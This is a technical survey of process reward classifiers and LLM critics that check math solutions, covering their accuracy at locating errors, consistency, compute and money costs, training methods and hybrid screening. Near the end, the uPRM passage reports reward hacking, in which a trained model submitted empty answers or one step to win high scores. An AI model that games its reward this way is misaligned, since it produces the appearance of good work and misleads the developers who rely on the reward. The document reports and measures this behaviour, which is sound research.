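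The number of runs needed for a stable verdict depends on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which covers 29 general tasks, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

All of these experiments used verdicts with only a few possible values, such as valid or invalid. A critic that has to name one of nine steps has more answers to choose from, so its repeat runs would probably agree less often.

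A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how stable judges were when they compared two answers to difficult questions. Individual runs by the small model Qwen3-8B matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of the questions, so many of its consistent verdicts depended on the order of the answers rather than their quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally repeatable, but swapping the order changed its verdict on only 2.0% of the questions.

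A classifier repeats its mistakes too, so rerunning it doesn't help reveal them. Disagreement between a critic's runs is more informative. Kong and colleagues used this disagreement to choose which solutions human experts should examine, as did *OPV*.

### Right step, wrong reason

A critic's written reason helps a user only if it is correct, and ProcessBench, as noted earlier, does not check this.

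*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) includes three critiques in which the critic names the same step as the human annotators but misdiagnoses the error. In one, about counting handshakes, the critic identifies the faulty step but changes the answer to 22, when the correct answer is 12. The paper therefore gives credit only if the critic also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution.

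This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it also requires more than locating the error. A critic may understand why a step fails without being able to solve the problem. The three examples don't show how common wrong reasons are.

The proof-checking results of Kong and colleagues provide better evidence on frequency. Requiring the right location and reason lowered the share of invalid proofs that critics correctly rejected by 12.3 points on average. The share of each critic's correct rejections that survived this test can be calculated from their results:

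| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Of these, rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.7 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 92 |

The critics that rejected the most proofs gave sound reasons for the smallest share of their rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its explanation was usually right. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many, but its explanation was bad or incomplete in a quarter of cases. Lenient critics may mostly catch obvious errors, which are easier to explain.

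Naik and colleagues found a similar rate with smaller models. About 85% of the errors that gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-35B reported with the 12 specialised prompts matched the known error in the proof. This figure is less certain than Kong and colleagues' because GPT-5 Mini identified the known errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations.

Roughly one in five or six correct rejections is based on a wrong or incomplete reason, at least for proofs. A wrong reason does little harm if the user only needs to discard bad solutions. It matters more when a person or another model tries to fix the solution, because the fix may leave the real error in place.

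A written reason can at least be checked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained its proof critic partly by checking whether the problems the critic reported were real, and attributes a large reduction in invented problems to this check.

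## What does each verdict cost in computation, time and money?

A step classifier only has to read a solution, whereas a prompted critic reads it and then writes about it. Writing is slower than reading because a network can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but has to run again for each token it writes, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

### Counting operations

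By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. The table applies this rule to a typical check.

| Check | Tokens | Operations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B classifier reads 700 tokens | 700 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 32B critic reads 1,000 tokens and writes 4,000 | 5,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 33 |
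| 32B critic reads once and writes eight critiques | 33,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 215 |

The single critique takes 33 times as much computation as the classifier's verdict, partly because the critic is 4.6 times larger. The remaining factor of about 7 comes from the extra tokens, so a 32B classifier would still need only about a seventh of the 32B critic's computation.

Critiques vary a lot in length. QwQ-32B wrote an average of 1,920 tokens per solution when it labelled training data for *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. At that length, a critique costs 19 times as much as the classifier's pass.

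The rule is approximate because it leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares each token with all the earlier ones. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. For a 32B model with 64 layers and internal vectors of 5,120 numbers, attention adds about 5% to the computation for a 4,000-token critique and about a third for a 32,000-token one.

The rule also overstates the computation needed by mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its 120 billion, so a 4,000-token critique from it needs about five times as many operations as the 7B classifier's pass. Outsiders can't apply the rule to models of undisclosed size, such as GPT-5.

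### Why writing takes longer than the count suggests

Operation counts also don't show most of the difference in speed. On each pass through the network, a graphics processor (GPU) has to load the model's parameters from its memory. A 32B model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 64 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can load about 3.35 terabytes per second, so each pass takes at least 19 milliseconds.

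The GPU loads the parameters once to read all 1,000 tokens of a prompt, and the arithmetic takes about 64 milliseconds at the GPU's top speed. It has to load the parameters again for each token it writes, so writing 4,000 tokens takes at least 76 seconds. Reading accounts for a fifth of the critic's operations but only about a thousandth of its time.

A GPU can reduce this waste by generating several critiques at once, because each load of the parameters then serves all of them. A vote over eight critiques therefore requires generating eight times as much text as one critique, but takes much less than eight times as long.

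### Measured operations and waiting times

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the costs of a classifier and a critic on problems from the 2025 AIME. Their classifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The critic was Heimdall, a 32B reasoning model trained to check solutions. A 32B model wrote the solutions.

They tested how well each checker helped choose among many answers to the same problem, not whether it could locate an error, so their accuracy results don't apply to locating errors. In their task, money saved on checking can pay for more candidate solutions, which often helps more than better checking. Someone who has to find the error in one given solution doesn't have that option. The cost measurements still apply, because a classifier can score every step in the same pass that scores the whole solution.

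Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. The classifier used 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations to check them, 2% of the computation used to write them. Heimdall used 3.1 × 10¹⁶ to check all 32 once, over 50% more than writing them took. By the rule of thumb, this is roughly 15,000 tokens per check, far more than in the example above.

The table shows average times in seconds on one H100. Heimdall checked every solution twice.

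| Solutions | Writing them | Classifier | Heimdall, two checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273.1 | 0.05 | 552.0 |
| 4 | 288.4 | 0.21 | 656.6 |
| 32 | 1,434.0 | 1.66 | 3,423.7 |
| 128 | 5,514.1 | 6.65 | 13,160.7 |

For 32 solutions, the critic needed about 150 times as many operations as the classifier but took about 2,000 times as long. The table also shows that writing critiques together saves time. Going from two critiques to eight added only 19% to the time, but once the GPU was fully occupied, going from 128 to 256 roughly doubled it.

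The 2,000-fold gap overstates the difference between the two methods because the critic was 21 times larger and checked every solution twice. If reading time grows in proportion to model size, a 32B classifier would take about 35 seconds to check the 32 solutions. Heimdall would take about 1,700 seconds to check all 32 once, roughly 50 times as long.

The gap can also be much smaller. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects comparisons of running time and output length from earlier work. In one, a scoring model took 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples and a writing model took 92.5 seconds, about five times as long. The writing model probably produced very short outputs. In another, the scoring model produced one token per verdict and the writing model produced about 900.

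### What a critique costs at current prices

Most users of the strongest critics pay the developer per token. The next table shows the cost of a critique with 1,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, at autumn 2026 prices from OpenAI's price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The vote column shows the cost of eight separate requests at full price.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One critique | Vote over eight |
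|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.21 | $1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.17 | $1.34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.042 | $0.34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0021 | $0.017 |

For all four models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and output accounts for 95% of the bill. Both companies offer large discounts on input that a model has recently processed, but even free input would cut the bill by only 5%, much less than shorter critiques would.

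The cheapest model costs a hundredth as much as the most expensive. It may be good enough for solutions like those in ProcessBench, but weak critics miss most of the errors in frontier models' proofs.

A classifier costs far less to run than a prompted critic. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 92,160 solutions in an estimated 4 to 6 hours on an L40S, a cheaper GPU than the H100. That is about 0.2 seconds per solution. Assuming the GPU rents for $2 an hour, scoring a million solutions would cost about $110. A million critiques would cost $2,100 from GPT-6 Luna and $210,000 from GPT-6 Astra.

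Running an open critic on rented hardware does not close this gap. When Heimdall generated 256 critiques at once, each took about 51 seconds of GPU time, or 3 cents at the same assumed rent.

### What it costs to train a classifier

The labels for a classifier's training data usually cost more than the training itself.

Human labels are the most expensive, and Zhang and colleagues call the cost prohibitive. VisualProcessBench's annotators each labelled about 73 solutions a day. At that pace, 100,000 solutions would take about 1,400 working days and cost roughly $550,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Hard2Verify's experts needed two and a half hours per solution, so the same number would take about 32,000 working days.

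Automatic labels cost computation instead. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* estimates the number of tokens that models had to write to label several training sets. For Monte Carlo labels, which require continuing each solution from every step, the estimate is

tokens per solution = S × K × R / 2,

where S is the number of steps, K is the number of continuations per step and R is the length of a full solution. The division by 2 reflects that continuations from later steps are shorter. With 8.845 steps, eight continuations and 625 tokens, this gives about 22,100 tokens per solution.

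| Training set | Labels | Solutions | Tokens per solution | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActPRM | One critique | 624,000 | 1,920 | 1.2 billion |
| Universal-PRM | Four critiques | 690,000 | 7,700 | 5.3 billion |
| Qwen team's Monte Carlo data | Eight continuations per step | 860,000 | 22,100 | 19.0 billion |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Continuations and one critique | 860,000 | 24,000 | 20.7 billion |

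Monte Carlo labels take over 11 times as many tokens as a critique, although they are less accurate on hard problems. The difference in computation is smaller because a small model can write the continuations. If a 7B model writes them and the critic is a 32B model, generating the text takes about 2.5 times as many operations for Monte Carlo labels as for a critique.

The estimate in the last row is probably too low, because the released Qwen classifiers appear to have come from the larger run that began with three million solutions, which would have taken about 72 billion tokens. The estimates also leave out the tokens used to write the solutions. For ActPRM, writing the pool of 1.06 million solutions adds about 0.7 billion tokens, more than half the number used for the labels.

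Monte Carlo labelling takes much more computation for long chains of thought. Doubling a solution's length roughly doubles both the number of steps to continue from and the length of each continuation, so labelling takes about four times as many tokens. At the same step length, a 10,000-token solution would need about 5.7 million tokens.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) estimates the chance of success at many points along a solution to find the tokens where a model's reasoning goes wrong. This took about 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs for 1,610 solutions, with an average of 0.6 hours for a grade-school problem and 7.5 hours for an AIME problem. Labelling only the ends of steps would take less GPU time, but the time would still increase with solution length in a similar way.

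Training on the finished labels is cheap by comparison. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as reading, because it also involves computing how to change the network's parameters. Training a 7B model for one pass over ActPRM's 624,000 solutions would take roughly 40 hours on one A100 running at 40% of its top speed, and would cost about $80 at the assumed rent.

Trained critics take even less computation to set up. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned a 14B critic in 1.5 hours and a 32B one in 4.5 hours, each on a single A100. The 1,000 example checks they used for training averaged only 1,037 tokens each. But a trained critic still has to write out every check, so this saving doesn't extend to running it.

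### When a classifier repays its training

A new classifier starts to save money once the critiques it replaces would have cost more than its training. The break-even volume is

N = set-up cost / (cost per critique − cost per classifier verdict).

Suppose a developer trains a classifier like ActPRM and pays GPT-6 Sol to write one 4,000-token critique for each of the 624,000 solutions. The labels cost about $26,200. Writing the solutions and training the model might add $400, for a total of $26,600. The table shows how many solutions the developer would have to check before the classifier became cheaper than each critic.

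| Critic replaced | Cost per solution | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, vote over eight | $0.34 | 79,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.21 | 127,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.17 | 158,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.042 | 635,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0021 | 13.4 million |

The break-even volume for a single critique by GPT-6 Sol is close to the number of training solutions. If the classifier replaces the same critic that labels its training data, the developer has already paid for 624,000 critiques. The break-even volume will then be slightly above 624,000 at any price per token, as long as the labels make up most of the set-up cost. A developer satisfied with GPT-6 Luna's verdicts would use Luna for the labels too, and would break even at about 865,000 solutions.

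These volumes don't include engineers' time, which could easily cost more than the labels. An extra $50,000 would nearly triple every figure in the table. A classifier may also need new labels when the solutions come from a different subject or a stronger model, so the set-up cost can recur.

Many users don't need to train a classifier, because they can download one that the Qwen team has released. They pay only to run it, so it is cheaper than a paid critic from the first solution they check.

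The calculation also leaves out differences in accuracy. The best critics are still more accurate than classifiers, especially on frontier models' proofs, and a missed error may cost more than the critique that would have caught it.

### Which uses can wait for a critic

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, launched in 2026, writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). At that speed, a 4,000-token critique takes 76 seconds. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times faster at double the price.

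In an audit, where someone checks finished work before relying on it, a minute's delay hardly matters. An expert may need more than an hour to check the same proof, and the critic's explanation can save some of that time. Delay matters even less when labelling training data, because nobody is waiting for any particular verdict and thousands of critiques can run in parallel.

OpenAI also charges less for requests that can wait. Its *Flagship models* page lists discounts for several models, including GPT-6 Luna, of 30% on eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% with an eight-hour window. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half price.

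A critic is much harder to use in search, where a program builds a solution step by step, generates several candidates for each step and uses a checker to decide which to keep. With nine steps and 16 candidates per step, one problem needs 144 checks. The program can check the 16 candidates together but can't start the next step until it has their verdicts. If each critique takes 76 seconds, the nine rounds take over 11 minutes and cost about $6 at GPT-6 Sol's prices. The 7B classifier needs about 29 seconds of GPU time for the same checks, which costs less than 2 cents.

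A left-to-right classifier can reduce computation further by storing its internal vectors for the earlier steps and processing only the newest step. A critic can store its vectors too, but it still has to generate a new critique for each verdict.

Small critics can still be practical for search. When Khalifa and colleagues used a trained 1.5B critic to guide search, accuracy on a set of competition problems was about 5 points higher than with a classifier built on the same model. They chose a small 3B model to write the solutions because search can be slow.

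When a model is trained on step-level rewards, the solutions are already complete, so one critique can label all the steps of a solution. But a training run with 1,000 updates and 8,192 solutions per update needs 8.2 million verdicts. These would cost about $344,000 from GPT-6 Sol, $17,000 from GPT-6 Luna, or $900 from the 7B classifier.

Each update also has to wait for its rewards, unless the developer keeps training the model on older solutions. In Montgomery and colleagues' measurements, writing solutions and critiquing each one once would have taken about 2.5 times as much computation as writing them alone, whereas the classifier added 2%.

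## Can one model combine the strengths of both?

A critic can work through a hard step and explain what is wrong with it, while a classifier takes little compute to run and gives the same answer every time. Researchers have tried to combine these strengths by fine-tuning critics, by training classifiers on critics' judgements, and by using long critiques only for doubtful cases.

### How ThinkPRM learned from 1,000 critiques

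Untrained critics often end without a usable verdict. One remedy is to train them for the task, as Khalifa and colleagues did with ThinkPRM. They took solutions from PRM800K, whose steps have human labels, and had QwQ-32B-Preview write four critiques of each. They kept a critique only if it had a readable verdict on every step, all its verdicts matched the human labels, and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, about half of them for solutions with a correct final answer.

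The base model then learned to reproduce these critiques word by word. The critiques contain about 8,000 step labels and about a million tokens of written checking. The written checking helps explain why so few labels were enough.

In a larger experiment, Khalifa and colleagues compared 65,000 critiques that matched the human labels on every step with 128,000 that only had to agree with the final answer. A 1.5B critic trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding a search for solutions.

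The table shows the effect of training on 1,000 critiques. Each model's task was to classify solutions from the Omni-MATH subset of ProcessBench as correct or incorrect. The scores are F1, and the other columns give the percentage of outputs without a usable verdict.

| Base model | F1, prompted | Unusable | F1, fine-tuned | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4 | 55.1 | 75.7 | 2.4 |
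| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.7 | 20.9 | 74.0 | 1.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 18.6 | 85.7 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.5 | 10.9 | 73.2 | 7.9 |

The smallest model gained 70 points, partly because more than half of its outputs had been unusable before training. The 14B model gained 18 points, but a better prompt could have achieved about half of that without training. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained model to find the first wrong step before answering yes or no, its score rose from 67.8 to 76.6.

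### Does ThinkPRM locate errors better than a classifier?

ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than a classifier trained from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K.

The trained critic's lead reached 15 points on 200 Omni-MATH solutions when the experimenters made it think for longer. Each time it finished, they added a phrase such as "Let me double check" and let it continue, for up to four rounds. When they did the same with the untrained critic, it got worse beyond 16,000 tokens.

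These scores appear to measure whether a checker can tell flawed solutions from sound ones, which is easier than locating the error. The critic's score for a solution was the probability of "yes" after the question "Is the solution correct?", and the classifier's was its score for the last step. The random baseline of 32.7 that Khalifa and colleagues report on Omni-MATH also suggests this. Flipping a coin for each solution would give an ordinary F1 of 32.5 for recognising sound solutions, while guessing the error's location at random would score far lower.

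Using the last step may also have put the classifier at a disadvantage. PRM800K has no labels after the first wrong step, so the classifier could have correctly flagged an early error and still approved the last step.

A direct test of error location gave a very different result. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) measured a balanced F1 of 63.3 on ProcessBench for ThinkPRM-14B, compared with 68.8 for the base model it was trained from. They were promoting a rival critic, and a second model had to extract the error's location from each critique, so the gap may not be exact. But it suggests that ThinkPRM's training improved its verdicts on whole solutions without making it better at locating errors.

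ThinkPRM's scores also cluster near 0 and 1. Another fault, which Khalifa and colleagues call "step label interference", is that once the model has marked a step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark the next ones wrong too. This does little harm to first-error location, where only the first "wrong" counts, but it would distort a measure such as PRMScore, which covers every step.

### Rewarding critiques that help to fix the solution

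Tang and colleagues released RefCritic in July 2025 after finding that training a critic to imitate a stronger model's critiques improved its verdicts but barely helped with revising solutions. They had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 such critiques and tested it on problems from the 2025 AIME. It judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, up from 51.8% before fine-tuning. But when the model that had written the solutions used these critiques to revise them, it reached the right answer 15.0% of the time, compared with 14.4% without any critique. Many of the critic's correct verdicts rested on shallow or faulty reasoning, and its advice was often vague.

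They therefore continued with reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes several critiques and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a critique is

reward = J + λR,

where J is 1 if the critic's verdict on the solution is right and 0 otherwise. R applies only when the critic correctly rejects a solution. The solving model then makes eight attempts to fix the solution using the critique, and R is the share that succeed. If three succeed and λ is 1, the reward is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. Because these attempts are expensive to generate, Tang and colleagues first trained for 600 updates with λ at 0, and then for 300 with λ at 1.

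The finished critic raised the solving model's accuracy after revision to 21.2%. A critic trained with the same number of updates but no reward for successful fixes raised it to 19.6%, so most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts.

RefCritic also became better at locating errors, although it was trained without step labels. Balanced F1 on ProcessBench rose from 49.7 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a prompted critic to 68.0 after training, and from 68.8 to 77.1 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Tang and colleagues didn't test how much each reward contributed to these gains.

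The critiques also grew longer during training, from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1 critic. By the rule of thumb used earlier, an 8,000-token critique from a 14B model takes about 26 times as much computation as a 7B classifier's verdict.

That classifier is also more competitive than Tang and colleagues' comparison suggests. They list Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 56.5, but that is the score of the older classifier trained on PRM800K. The released model scores 73.5, less than 4 points below the better RefCritic model, which is twice its size.

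### Other ways to train a critic

Three other projects fine-tuned critics on written analyses but used different evidence to select them.

She, Liu and colleagues (2025) used human labels to train R-PRM, a 7B critic. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses of each PRM800K case, then trained the critic on the about 289,000 analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels. Next, they sampled several analyses of the same step and trained the critic to prefer those with the right verdict.

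In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on Monte Carlo labels. They divided the model's success rate after each step by its rate before the step, and marked the step as wrong if the ratio fell below 0.8. In the invented cosine example, seven of eight continuations succeed after paragraph 1 but only three after paragraph 2. The ratio is 3/7, or 0.43, so the method correctly marks paragraph 2 as wrong, though the lenient hard label had approved it. QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to test it. Consensus filtering against a critic's labels left 23,000 examples.

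In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) created training data without human labels or known answers. Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. One check that agreed with the vote on every step became the training example. In a sample of 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

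The table compares the trained critics with their base models on ProcessBench. R-PRM's score is based on the average of ten analyses per step. Zheng and colleagues reported the 19.9 for its base model, based on a vote over eight critiques. Tang and colleagues reported the other base-model scores and ThinkPRM's score.

| Trained critic | Base model | Evidence used in training | Base model, prompted | After training |
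|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Human step labels | 19.9 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Monte Carlo and critic labels | 67.5 | 75.2 |
| ScalePRM, with reasons | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Vote over 16 checks | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| RefCritic-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Final answers and successful fixes | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| RefCritic-R1-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Final answers and successful fixes | 68.8 | 77.1 |
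| ThinkPRM-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Human step labels | 68.8 | 63.3 |

Training helped most where the base model was a poor critic. The R1 models, which already reason at length, gained at most 8 points. Voting over eight checks raises GenPRM-7B's score from 75.2 to 80.5, above the best 72B classifier's 78.3. But Zhao and colleagues report 83.7 for QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training analyses and had no critic training itself. Their own 32B critic reached 82.6 with eight votes. Fine-tuning has produced good small critics, but it has not beaten QwQ-32B in these tests.

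Preference training raised R-PRM's score from 65.2 to 70.4, partly by making the model stricter. On Omni-MATH, it located 55.5% of the errors after this training, up from 40.1%, but accepted 65.6% of the sound solutions, down from 75.5%.

### Does the critic need to write?

R-PRM and GenPRM provide better evidence than ThinkPRM that writing an analysis helps a model locate errors. R-PRM uses the same base model and human labels as the classifier that scored 56.5, and it scores 14 points higher. The comparison is not quite even, because R-PRM was also trained on a 70B model's analyses and evaluates each step ten times.

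Zhao and colleagues compared GenPRM, limited to one attempt per step, with a second 7B model that they trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer "yes" or "no" for each step without an analysis. The second model scored 60.0, and GenPRM scored 75.2. Most of the benefit came from the written reasoning. When GenPRM could also write and run test programs, its score with eight votes rose by only about a point, from 79.3 to 80.5.

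Rahman and colleagues found the opposite. Their critic scored 65.7 when it explained each step and 67.5 when it gave only the labels. This may be because GenPRM started from a reasoning model, which could already check its own work at length, whereas ScalePRM started from an ordinary one. Tang and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen model still wrote critiques of fewer than 500 tokens after fine-tuning, and its judgements remained shallow. Written reasons may add little unless the model has learned to use them to check the steps.

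### Turning a critic into a classifier

If no written critique is needed, a classifier can learn to reproduce a critic's judgements in a single pass. Classifiers such as ActPRM have already learned from the labels of a strong outside critic. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, replaces the outside critic with the classifier's own base model and uses no human labels or known answers.

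The base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a solution and responds to each step with a plus or a minus. The researchers read off the probabilities of these two symbols instead of letting it write a critique. The plausibility of a first error at step j is

plausibility(j) = p₀⁺ × p₁⁺ × … × p₍ⱼ₋₁₎⁺ × pⱼ⁻,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after a step. For "no error", it is the product of all the p⁺ values.

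Suppose the model gives paragraphs 0 to 3 of the cosine solution plus-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. An error at paragraph 2 has a plausibility of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. "No error" has a plausibility of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.13, and every other position is below 0.2. The most plausible verdict is paragraph 2, which is correct.

Used directly, this method is a weak checker. Scoring about 13 solutions together in one text improves it, because the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A classifier, uPRM, was then trained to propose error positions that receive a high joint score. The joint score could also be high when every solution was marked wrong at its first step, or when none was marked wrong, so a penalty applies when more than about three-quarters of the proposals are either "first step" or "no error".

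After training, uPRM scores each solution separately, like any other classifier. The table compares its balanced F1 on ProcessBench with that of the same model judging by its plus and minus probabilities.

| Subset | Base model's probabilities | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |
| Average | 37.2 | 48.4 |

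uPRM's 11-point gain is over a judge that writes no critique. In Tang and colleagues' test, the same base model scored 49.7 when it wrote one. The prompts differed, but uPRM seems to have gained about as much from training as the base model gains from writing a critique, and uPRM needs only one pass per solution.

uPRM is still poor at locating errors by current standards. On Omni-MATH it accepts 48% of the sound solutions, while the classifier trained on PRM800K's human labels accepts 86%. The researchers acknowledge that uPRM may lag behind the best supervised classifiers at locating errors, and they consider it more promising as a reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B using a supervised classifier with the same architecture as uPRM, the model soon learned to submit empty answers, which the classifier rated highly. With uPRM, this kind of reward hacking began later and was milder, with the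 model writing one correct step and then stopping.

A critic's written checks make better training labels than its bare probabilities. Rahman and colleagues also ran their method with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both the labeller and the model being trained. The version that outputs only labels scored 61.8 when trained on single checks and 65.1 when trained on the vote over 16 checks. Both scores are well above uPRM's 48.4 and the 49.7 that the same model scored as a prompted critic. A model can apparently outdo its own critiques by learning from thousands of them, perhaps because random mistakes partly cancel out during training, but this would not teach it to catch errors that it consistently misses.

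When Rahman and colleagues showed the 32B labeller the correct answer, the trained model scored 66.4, below the 67.5 it reached with the vote. They found that the labeller tended to approve flawed steps that led to the right answer and reject sound steps that led to a wrong one.

### Screening with one check and confirming with another

A classifier that takes little compute could also score every step, with a critic examining only the doubtful ones. No published experiment seems to have tested this pairing at locating errors. ActPRM used a similar arrangement to choose training solutions for QwQ-32B to label, but the finished classifier runs without a critic.

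The closest tested systems use one trained critic that can work quickly or slowly. In *Dyve*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to check a solution step by step. If a step is clearly right, Dyve outputs a single plus sign. Otherwise it writes an analysis, which can run to thousands of tokens. It stops at the first step it labels wrong.

Dyve averaged 55.8 on ProcessBench. It took a little longer than a version that gave only quick verdicts, but less time than the untrained base model. Training it on examples of when to analyse a step at length helped most on hard problems, raising its score from 56.0 to 58.3 on MATH and from 37.7 to 47.2 on Omni-MATH.

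Dyve scored well above the 42.0 that Zhong and colleagues measured for its untrained base model. But Tang and colleagues got 68.8 from the same base model, 13 points more than Dyve. Dyve saves time, but it may lose considerable accuracy in doing so.

In a later paper, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, let disagreement decide when to think longer. Their critic, FlexiVe, first makes k quick checks of the whole solution. It accepts the most common verdict if

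(number of checks that give this verdict) / k ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold the user sets, and error locations that nearly match count as the same verdict. Otherwise it makes k/8 slow checks, with a minimum of one. With k = 8 and τ = 0.75, for example, six matching verdicts settle the matter, and five lead to one slow check.

Quick checks used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than slow ones, but without training, only 39% to 56% of the errors they reported were real. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained the quick mode on the BIG-Bench Mistake data, rewarding it for naming the exact step containing the error and penalizing outputs of unsuitable length. Starting with eight quick checks, FlexiVe scored higher than the baseline on the MATH subset of ProcessBench while generating about a third as many tokens.

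This rule fails when a critic consistently overlooks an error, because all eight quick checks will approve the solution and the slow check will never run. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models (2025)* proposes measuring doubt by how much the critic's reasoning about a step varies, but this could fail in the same way.

By the operation counts above, a critique takes about 33 times as much computation as a classifier pass. If a separate classifier checked every solution and referred 30% of them to a critic, the pair would need roughly a third of the computation required to critique every solution.

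The saving would be much smaller on frontier models' proofs. On the 100 Hard2Verify solutions used to test it, the 72B Qwen classifier flagged 64 of the 82 flawed solutions and 8 of the 18 sound ones. A critic would still have to check the 72 flagged solutions, and the 18 flawed ones that the classifier missed would go unchecked. If GPT-5 located errors in the flagged solutions at its overall rate of 68%, the pair would find about 53% of all the errors. The share could be higher, because the errors that the classifier misses may also be harder for GPT-5. The pair would raise fewer false alarms, since both models would have to flag a sound solution. Screening is therefore probably most useful where most solutions are sound and the classifier seldom misses a flawed one.
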